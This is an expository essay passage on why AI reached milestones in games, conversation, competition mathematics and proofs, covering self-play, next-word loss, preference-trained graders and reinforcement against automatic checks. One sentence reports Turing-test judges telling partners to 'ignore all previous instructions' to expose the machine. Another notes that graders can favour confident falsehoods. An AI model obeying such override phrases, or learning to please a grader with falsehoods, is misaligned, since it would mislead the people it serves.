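Some of these standards are harder to meet than others, so the date of the draughts milestone depends heavily on which one is used. In 1963 Arthur Samuel's program won a single game against a capable player, and exaggerated accounts later described the game as "solved". Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, and their 1994 rematch was left unfinished, so it did not settle which was better. Schaeffer and colleagues judge that Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996. In 2007 they proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw,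 and produced a strategy that never loses. They had worked backwards from the end of the game to determine whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, loss or draw, then searched forwards until the lines of play needed for the proof reached those positions. The final proof therefore did not rely on human estimates of how good a position was.

Poker has an exact score too, but luck makes it a noisy measure of skill. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against five professionals at a time, using a statistical method to remove some of the luck. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. This was fairly good evidence that it was better than break-even (*p* = 0.028), but much less decisive than a score of 100–0. In a second test, five copies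 of Pluribus played one professional at a time and won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

### Why equally clear rules gave such different dates

The difficulty of writing a good evaluation function seems to explain the long wait for Go better than the number of positions does. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, chess about 10^47, shogi about 10^71 and Go about 10^170. The smaller games fell first, but the gaps in time do not match the gaps in size. Chess has some 10^26 times as many positions as draughts and fell within three years of it. Shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, so shogi and Go fell at about the same time, although they differ in size far more than draughts and chess do.

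A game's size can also exaggerate its difficulty. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, according to the Libratus paper, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). But a bet of $100 hardly differs from one of $101, so a program can treat many of these points as the same.

Hidden information matters more in poker. Two-player limit hold'em, a simpler version with fixed bet sizes, has only about 10^13 decision points, far fewer than the number of positions in draughts. Yet researchers did not find a nearly perfect strategy for it until 2015, eight years after draughts was solved. Decision points and positions are different units, so the size comparison is only rough.

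Ordinary search fails when players can't see everything. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, played in turns with the first player's choice hidden. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will choose each option a third of the time. All three moves then have an expected value of 0, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But an opponent who notices can switch to paper and win every time. The value of a move depends on how often a player makes it, which is also why bluffing works only in moderation.

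Poker programs learn how often to take each action. Libratus and Pluribus used versions of a self-play method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After a simulated hand, the program calculates what each alternative would have earned. For example, if folding would have returned −1, calling 2 and raising 5, and the program had been choosing each a third of the time, its average return was 2. It subtracts this average from each return and adds the results, −3, 0 and +3, to its running "regrets" for the three actions. It then raises more often in future. During play, Pluribus also calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its cards. It plans against opponents who may switch between four styles for the rest of the hand.

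Computing power clearly helped in some games. The Chinook team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to compute its database of positions with up to eight pieces, but needed only a month to repeat the work in 2001. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 chips just to generate games. The idea of learning through self-play was already available in the 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned from about 1.5 million games against itself. In 1998 it narrowly lost a 100-game match to the world champion. Go programmers could have copied the idea then, but they didn't have networks and computers on AlphaGo's scale.

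In poker, better algorithms probably mattered more than faster machines. Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server and played on two ordinary processors. Brown and Sandholm put the cloud computing cost of the basic strategy at about $144.

Practice also takes more time and computing in some games than in others. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games of Go against itself. Playing that many ten-minute StarCraft matches one after another in real time would take about 93 years. Developers can speed the game up and run many copies, but simulating a match still requires far more computing than applying the rules of Go.

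Go is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a clear criterion is enough for AI to succeed. The first Go program dates from 1970, and capable people worked on the game for decades with an undisputed rule for who had won. Yet Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo won ten years earlier than many experts had expected. The exact score was very useful once developers had networks that could learn from it, but it gave little indication of when they would have them.

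### StarCraft and Angry Birds

In StarCraft II, players build bases and armies in real time and see only part of the map. The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when AI, given a video of the screen, would beat the best human players at least half the time. If "the best" means professionals in general, AlphaStar met the standard of play in 2019. It ranked above 99.8% of human players and, according to the research group AI Impacts, reached Grandmaster level with human-like limits on its view of the map and clicking speed.

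If "the best" means the very best player, AlphaStar did not meet the criterion, since it won games against the champion Serral only when he was playing under heavy restrictions. It also received data directly from the game instead of learning to read the screen, so it did not meet the full wording whichever meaning of "the best" is used. A system with faster clicking and an added image reader might have met it, but nobody had publicly shown this by early 2023.

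A system that beats a champion may still lose to people later. Brown and Sandholm point out that, with experience, people learned to beat the StarCraft II system and a similar one for the team game Dota 2. They suggest this was possible because the training methods did not guarantee a strategy that no opponent could exploit. The best Go programs can also be exploited: in 2022 researchers used machine learning to find strategies that people can use against them.

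Angry Birds looks much easier than any of these, but by February 2023 no AI had publicly beaten the best human players on new levels, and there appears to be no such result since. The player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, the picture is simple, and the game scores the result within seconds. In the 2016 survey, the median answers were a 50% chance that AI would beat the best players within four years and a 90% chance within six, and both periods had ended by February 2023.

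The most likely explanation is that no leading laboratory seriously tried. Academic teams had been entering programs in an Angry Birds competition since 2012, but the game attracted far less effort than chess or Go. IBM's team worked on Deep Blue for eight years and designed its own chips. The survey question was whether a well-resourced laboratory *could* build such a system within a year, so the missing result doesn't prove the experts wrong. A 2026 model might manage it with little extra work, but the milestone won't count as met until someone runs the test and publishes the result.

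The dates in the table therefore reflect investment as well as difficulty. Clear rules probably attracted some of that investment, since they make a victory easy to demonstrate. But a clear rule is little help in predicting the date of a milestone that nobody is working on.

### What carried over to other tasks

Each of these systems learned to play only one game. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each, so the copy trained on chess could not play Go. Self-play also could not teach AlphaZero language, because its network takes an encoded board as input and outputs only moves and a value.

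The methods carried over to some problems outside games. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Google DeepMind (2017) had presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards learning where human knowledge is too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. But the method needs a substitute for the rule that determines the winner of a game, and small talk has none. When Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, it added a language model trained on human writing. In 2022 Cicero played on one website, where its results put it in the top tenth of those with at least two games.

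In early 2023, ChatGPT could explain its chess moves plausibly but then made impossible ones, almost the reverse of Deep Blue. By 2026, language models could finish long video games without special training. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, the newer Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. The newsletter had predicted in January, with 80% confidence, that a general model would play a game of this kind as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, and by August it considered that standard met.

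These runs show that broad skills can carry over to a game, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar games. *Pokémon Red* came out in 1996, *FireRed* is a remake of it, and online guides to both are plentiful, so the models had probably read a good deal about them. *Slay the Spire 2*, a recent card game, is a harder test. Planned Obsolescence describes a project in which AI agents won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, even with software tailored to the game. A top human player with 50 hours of practice would do much better. The game has a clear rule for winning and losing, but the agents had not played millions of games to learn from it.

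## Conversation: imitation without a grader

Fluent conversation is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first. No rule defines a good conversation, yet by the end of 2022 language models could chat about almost anything while still making multiplication errors that anyone could check with a pocket calculator.

### Predicting the next word

AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games, but a language model starts by imitating text that people have already written. Its loss on a text of *T* words is the average of its penalties for the individual words. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

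*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Here *w*ₜ is the word that the writer used in position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the network gave to that word after reading the earlier ones. Suppose someone asks a friend how a film was, and the friend answers "Better than expected". With training, the network's probabilities for the three words might improve like this:

- Before: 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, so *L* = (3.91 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 2.30
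- After: 0.05, 0.8 and 0.25, so *L* = (3.00 + 0.22 + 1.39)/3 = 1.54

The loss is exact, but a computer can calculate it only for text that someone has already written. When the network writes a new reply, there is no original to compare it with, so developers can't use the loss to judge whether the reply is good.

The network gets the lowest loss by matching people's habits, including their variety. If 70% of people answer the phone with "hello" and 30% with "hi", a network that gives "hello" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has 1.39. A program writes text by drawing a word at random according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. If those probabilities matched human writing perfectly, nobody could tell the output from a person's.

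*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, also treats people's inability to tell the model's text from human text as a potentially important measure of quality, because training aims to match human text. Training and the Turing test both favour resemblance to people, so imitation works unusually well on this test. It would work less well on a test of whether a conversation was wise or useful.

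### Learning from people's preferences

A network trained only to imitate web text may respond to a question with three more questions, as if continuing a page of exam questions. Developers want answers, but writing thousands of example answers is slow. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of training methods, notes that people find it easier to compare a model's outputs than to demonstrate good behaviour.

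OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used such comparisons to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, which it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first wrote some example replies for GPT-3 to imitate. Labellers then ranked several replies to the same request from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a learned grader to predict their preferences. The grader gives each reply a score *r*. For a pair in which people preferred reply *w* to reply *l*, its loss is

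−ln *σ*(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If the grader scores the preferred reply 2 and the other 1, then *σ*(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the scores, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the labellers never have to rate a reply on an absolute scale.

In the last stage, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on the grader's scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitating model limited how much the new model could exploit the grader's mistakes. After this training, labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

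Conversation is still a human-judged task when a learned grader scores it, because the grader only predicts people's opinions. The same is true when developers give a grader a written rubric. GPT-3 could also write convincing text before it had any such grader.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt for a few paragraphs, though it often drifted off topic. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and InstructGPT in early 2022. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT.

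"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3's writing with 25 news headlines. About 80 Americans took a quiz for each size of model. Under each headline they read either the real article or one of about 200 words by the model, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. They were right 86% of the time when the machine's articles came from a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time with the full GPT-3. Random guessing would have given 50%.

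The same researchers gave the same network simple exercises that a computer can check, with some worked examples in the prompt:

| Exercise | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 26% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 9% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29% |
| One-digit problems such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21% |
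| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.4% |

The researchers searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model was not simply reproducing sums from that text. Many of its wrong answers came from errors such as failing to carry a 1.

Models did no better at competition mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check. GPT-3 solved 5.2% of them, and GPT-2 solved 6.9% after extra training on mathematics. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that larger models were "automatically solving most other text-based tasks", but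 estimated that on the existing trend a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH.

That extrapolation failed quickly. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion adjustable values, got about half the problems right by producing many solutions to each and taking the most common answer. Minerva had also learned by imitation, from web pages and papers full of mathematics. So imitation could teach mathematics too, but fluent writing came first. Arithmetic stayed unreliable for longer. In December 2023 a reader of *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, complained that ChatGPT "hasn't even learned how to multiply yet".

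The sums show that one kind of system, with one kind of training, did a human-judged task before a checkable one. Calculators could add long before, so the result isn't evidence of when machines in general could do so. Difficulty for people doesn't explain the order, since most people find it much easier to add two five-digit numbers than to write a plausible news story. Competition mathematics is a better counterexample among AI milestones, because in 2021 no specialised system could do it well either.

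Tokenization, which splits text into pieces, contributed to the failures along with the missing check. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word, so the model doesn't receive the separate letters it would need to reverse. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of some 250 studies, reports that models split large numbers unpredictably, which makes the digits harder to line up.

### Turing tests of language models

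Turing (1950) did not set a clear pass mark. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast, and that Turing's criterion was whether judges were wrong as often with the machine as with a man imitating a woman. Confusing the two has made the test easier. In 2014, as the Daily Dot reported, organisers at the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed because it fooled 33% of judges in five-minute chats.

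The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a more careful series of tests. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, to check that judges could spot a weak machine. In the first test, held publicly online and reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. In a later controlled version with five-minute chats, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

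In both of these tests a judge talked to one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the harder three-party design, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine side by side and has to pick the person. They published the final version, with a longer follow-up, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each took part in eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human partner. A round lasted up to five minutes, and the median conversation had eight messages. These are the shares of games in which judges picked the machine as the human:

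| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | – |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%), too far above the 50% expected from guessing to be chance. GPT-4.5 beat students' classmates even though the students could ask about local slang and places to eat on campus.

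The "persona" was a prompt that told the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and followed internet culture. The prompt without a persona told the model only that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, and gave some background such as recent news. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They argue that using one is fair, since every program needs instructions and a model without any would fail by admitting that it was an AI. But it means that people worked out part of how to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. The human partners got no similar instructions, which might have helped them too.

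The 15-minute follow-up used 205 new participants and 396 games, with about 22 messages in each conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. GPT-5 did only slightly better than chance, but the judges still couldn't identify the humans.

Other researchers have found similar results in more demanding settings, mostly with small samples. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, a language and culture expected to make imitation harder. At the end, judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Judges could be moderately better than chance and still get this result in so few games. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) was much larger, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges, but conversation was only one of its six tasks.

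Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by asking a system to imitate one particular person. They gave it ten years of private messages written by a member of their team, whose friends and colleagues acted as judges. When the system competed with the real person, judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend who was also pretending to be that person, judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs clearly from chance.

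### What a five-minute chat leaves open

In 61% of the games in the 2025 study, judges made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Imitation should work best in small talk, because people have written so much about their weekends and feelings. Judges did better when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

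Nobody knows how the models would do against experts who had an hour, practice with feedback and a reward for being right. Evidence about longer conversations is mixed. In the five-minute games, judges did better against LLaMa when they talked longer, but tripling the time limit did not help. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which had people identify AI-written group discussions, also found no significant effect of length.

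A pass also doesn't show that the machine's statements were true or its advice good. Judges often took gaps in knowledge as a sign of being human, so a machine can improve its chances of passing by seeming ignorant.

A bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a much stricter standard. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the loser's $20,000 stake goes to charity. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Even a machine that nobody could tell from the people would finish in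 the top two of four only about half the time, or slightly more because ties count in its favour.

Kurzweil didn't claim victory after Eugene Goostman. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open, and no computer appears to have passed under its rules. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a pass in time at 85% on Matthew Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

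### Why conversation could fall without a checker

Three conditions seem to have made the difference, and the first is the number of human examples. People have filled the internet with chats, arguments, letters and stories, and every word gives a network something to predict. Turing's argument about rewards applies here, since a pupil learns far more from a text than from a verdict of right or wrong. Mathematics, by contrast, makes up only a small fraction of online text. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a small model 23 gigabytes of extra problems and solutions, it matched a model 130 times larger that had not seen them. *Language Model Behavior* reports that models do arithmetic much better with numbers that appear often in text. Both results suggest that the number of examples matters even for tasks whose answers can be checked.

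Conversation also tolerates errors. "How was your weekend?" has many acceptable answers, and one dull sentence does little harm, but a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A model that gets each of five digits right 62% of the time, independently, gets all five right only 9% of the time, about as often as GPT-3 added five-digit numbers correctly. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes how researchers at Stanford re-marked such sums with partial credit, which listeners give all the time in conversation. The ability to add three-digit numbers had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models when only fully correct answers counted, but with partial credit it grew gradually. Jason Wei, who later proposed verifier's law, replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters.

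Finally, people can judge a reply at once. A labeller needs no training to see which of two replies makes more sense, so a company can collect many thousands of comparisons cheaply. This condition mattered more for turning a text predictor into something people wanted to talk to than for basic fluency, which GPT-3 had without it. But a quick reader can easily miss a confident falsehood, and a grader trained on that reader's choices will then favour the falsehood too.

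Such conditions are easy to list afterward, and knowing them would not have let anyone predict the date. Aaronson comes closest to having used one in advance. In 2014 he thought that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet should produce something vastly better than Eugene Goostman. He wondered why the experts weren't trying it and assumed they had a good reason. The text already existed, but the networks and computers that could make use of it took several more years. Progress in Go had depended on much the same advances in networks and computers, though Go programs had an exact score to learn from instead of text.

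### Was it only a weak test?

Some critics would say that conversation never fell, and that machines only beat a poor test of it. *RogueAI* (2026) argues that nobody solved the Turing test, and that the assumption behind it, that fluent and fitting text is a scarce sign of thought, stopped being true. This is a good objection to treating a pass as proof of intelligence. It is weaker as a defence of the claim about order, because many people had expected machines to produce fluent and fitting text late.

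The counterexample also doesn't depend on the Turing test. GPT-3's news stories and failed sums date from 2020, five years before any model passed the three-party version. The test can also underrate a fluent machine. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 games, judges mistook GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, for a person 20% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, although few people would rather talk to ELIZA. In the later study, some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

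The objection holds for stricter versions of the milestone. The three-party result appeared in March 2025, and AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, so by those definitions conversation fell only four months before competition mathematics. If the conversation milestone requires a machine to pass Kurzweil and Kapor's two-hour interviews, competition mathematics fell first.

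## Mathematics and programming: practice against automatic checks

Language models could chat before they could add reliably, but they then improved quickly at mathematics and programming. In 2021 they failed most school competition problems, and by the autumn of 2026 they were settling questions that had been open for decades. In between, developers added a stage of training in which a model practises on problems and a program checks its attempts.

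### Marking a group of attempts

An automatic check can compare the model's final answer with an answer key. For code, the check is usually a test suite, which runs the code on sample inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For proofs, it can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows the rules of logic. An attempt normally scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

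The Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely used version of this training in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt *i* scores *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*

where *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes the words in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

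Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one.

If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Practice is therefore most useful on problems the model sometimes solves. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail scores over many examples gives a graded score. This helps developers measure a model, but it doesn't help the model learn from a problem it always fails.

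Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the words in any bad step that happened to precede a correct answer. As with moves in Go, separating the good steps from the bad takes many attempts.

### Why imitation had to come first

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on any one attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is 90% when *p* is 0.25, 34% when it is 0.05 and 0.8% when it is 0.001. An untrained network that picked at random from 50,000 tokens would produce a given 20-token solution about once in 10^94 attempts. In Go self-play, one side always wins, so even a beginner has wins to learn from.

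Imitation raises *p* enough for practice to begin. In 2021 OpenAI tested Codex, a model that had learned to predict public code, on 164 short programming problems. Its code passed the tests for 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and for 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass. GPT-3, which had seen much less code, solved none. Reinforcement learning can make this sort of occasional success regular.

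This helps explain why language models learned conversation before mathematics and programming. Imitation was enough for conversation, but practice against automatic checks could start only after imitation had made the models fairly competent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) gives unusually direct public evidence that the practice itself works. DeepSeek trained a model that had already learned from text by reinforcement learning on problems with automatic checks, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

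Some of this improvement may come from making better use of what the models had already learned by imitation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them when given hundreds. The models in that study were fairly small and had modest amounts of practice. It seems unlikely that the models of 2026 found new proofs only by repeating what a model trained by imitation alone would occasionally have written, but nobody appears to have run the same comparison on them.

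### From school problems to full marks

| Date | Test | Best AI result | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH (school competitions) | 6.9% | Answer key |
| July 2024 | Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points, silver standard | Proof checker, then people |
| July 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42, gold standard | People |
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | Program |
| July 2026 | Mathematical Olympiad | 42 of 42 | People |
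| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 97.6% | Program |

In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 94.8% on MATH, compared with 60.3% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and some of the gain came from the extra computing that o1 used for each answer.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of them and finished one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and each scored 35 points within the contest's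 time limits, but no AI system solved problem 6.

A model from the Chinese company RedNote then achieved the first perfect score by an AI, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). *Наздогнав людей* ("It Has Caught Up with People") (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Huawei also announced full marks, and that RedNote had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks. An American investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, but he tested them himself, outside the official grading.

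For FrontierMath, Epoch AI commissioned much harder problems from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. The benchmark's hardest part, Tier 4, lasted little more than a year. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

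Published problems can end up in a model's training text, so unpublished ones make a better test. For First Proof, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians took ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* that OpenAI solved five.

AI models also improved at programming over the same years. In 2023, the best model in the original SWE-bench study fixed about 2% of its real software problems. By the end of 2025, the best models fixed about 80% of the problems in a version that people had screened for quality. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

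### How early Olympiad gold came

In late 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how abruptly AI would improve, and looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold standard at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) had just described a system that could prove two problems adapted from the Olympiad.

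AI systems won gold in the last year of the bet. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, but this is weak evidence about their wider argument, since neither expected it. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and by his definition none did. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano chose the hardest problem by a rule based on the branches of mathematics involved, and under that rule the hardest that year was problem 3.

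Forecasting tournaments were no more optimistic. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert in the field expected Olympiad gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) expected it in 2035. The two groups put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8.6% and 2.3% respectively. In a 2021 tournament organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, the median forecast for the best MATH score by June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual best score was about 50%. AI researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to win the Putnam competition around 2050 and to prove important new theorems around 2060.

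These forecasters knew that mathematics has right answers, but they couldn't easily have foreseen that imitation would soon make language models good enough to benefit from practice. Someone who relied only on the existence of a clear success criterion would have beaten the superforecasters in 2022, but would have been just as confident in 2002, when they would have been badly wrong.

Forecasts made after the method had been shown to work were more accurate. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of that year's Olympiad, which it did in July. But the author still underestimated AI's progress in research mathematics, giving only a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal or conference by the end of the year. By August she thought AI had met that criterion in spirit, though not clearly to the letter.

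### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In May 2026 an AI from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested at the time that such results might stay rare. Gasarch admits in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) that this "did not age well". In August OpenAI published ten more results, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Solving each problem cost under $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, but Willison points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

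On 1 September Gasarch and Lance Fortnow, who share a blog on the theory of computing, agreed that a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem might be some way off. A week later OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. A mathematician compared OpenAI's result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*.

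On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies it was given more than 3,700. A proof checker could in principle have judged a proof of any of them, so checkability can't explain why the AI solved some and not others.

The result that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October shows what a proof checker can do. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false values for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. For example, setting *a* and *c* to true meets both "*a* or *b* or not *c*" and "not *a* or *c* or *d*". Checking a proposed choice is easy, but trying every choice for *n* variables takes up to 2^*n* attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

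Better methods had reduced this to roughly 2^(0.39*n*). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* > 0, so the number multiplying *n* could never fall to zero. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers used to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either.

Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, give the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

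2^O(*n* log log *n*/√(log *n*))

The number multiplying *n* is now about log log *n*/√(log *n*). It shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually drops below any positive value of *c* in the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, it is about 0.66 for 2^100 variables, 0.13 for 2^10,000 and 0.02 for 2^1,000,000.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best proven bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Only a proof, not a test suite, could show that the algorithm beats exhaustive search, because no computer could hold an input on which it does.

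OpenAI's proof is partly in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small, trusted program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the only important thing left to check is whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what people think they mean. Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it expresses the intended result. The bound proved in Lean is slightly weaker than the one in the paper, but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

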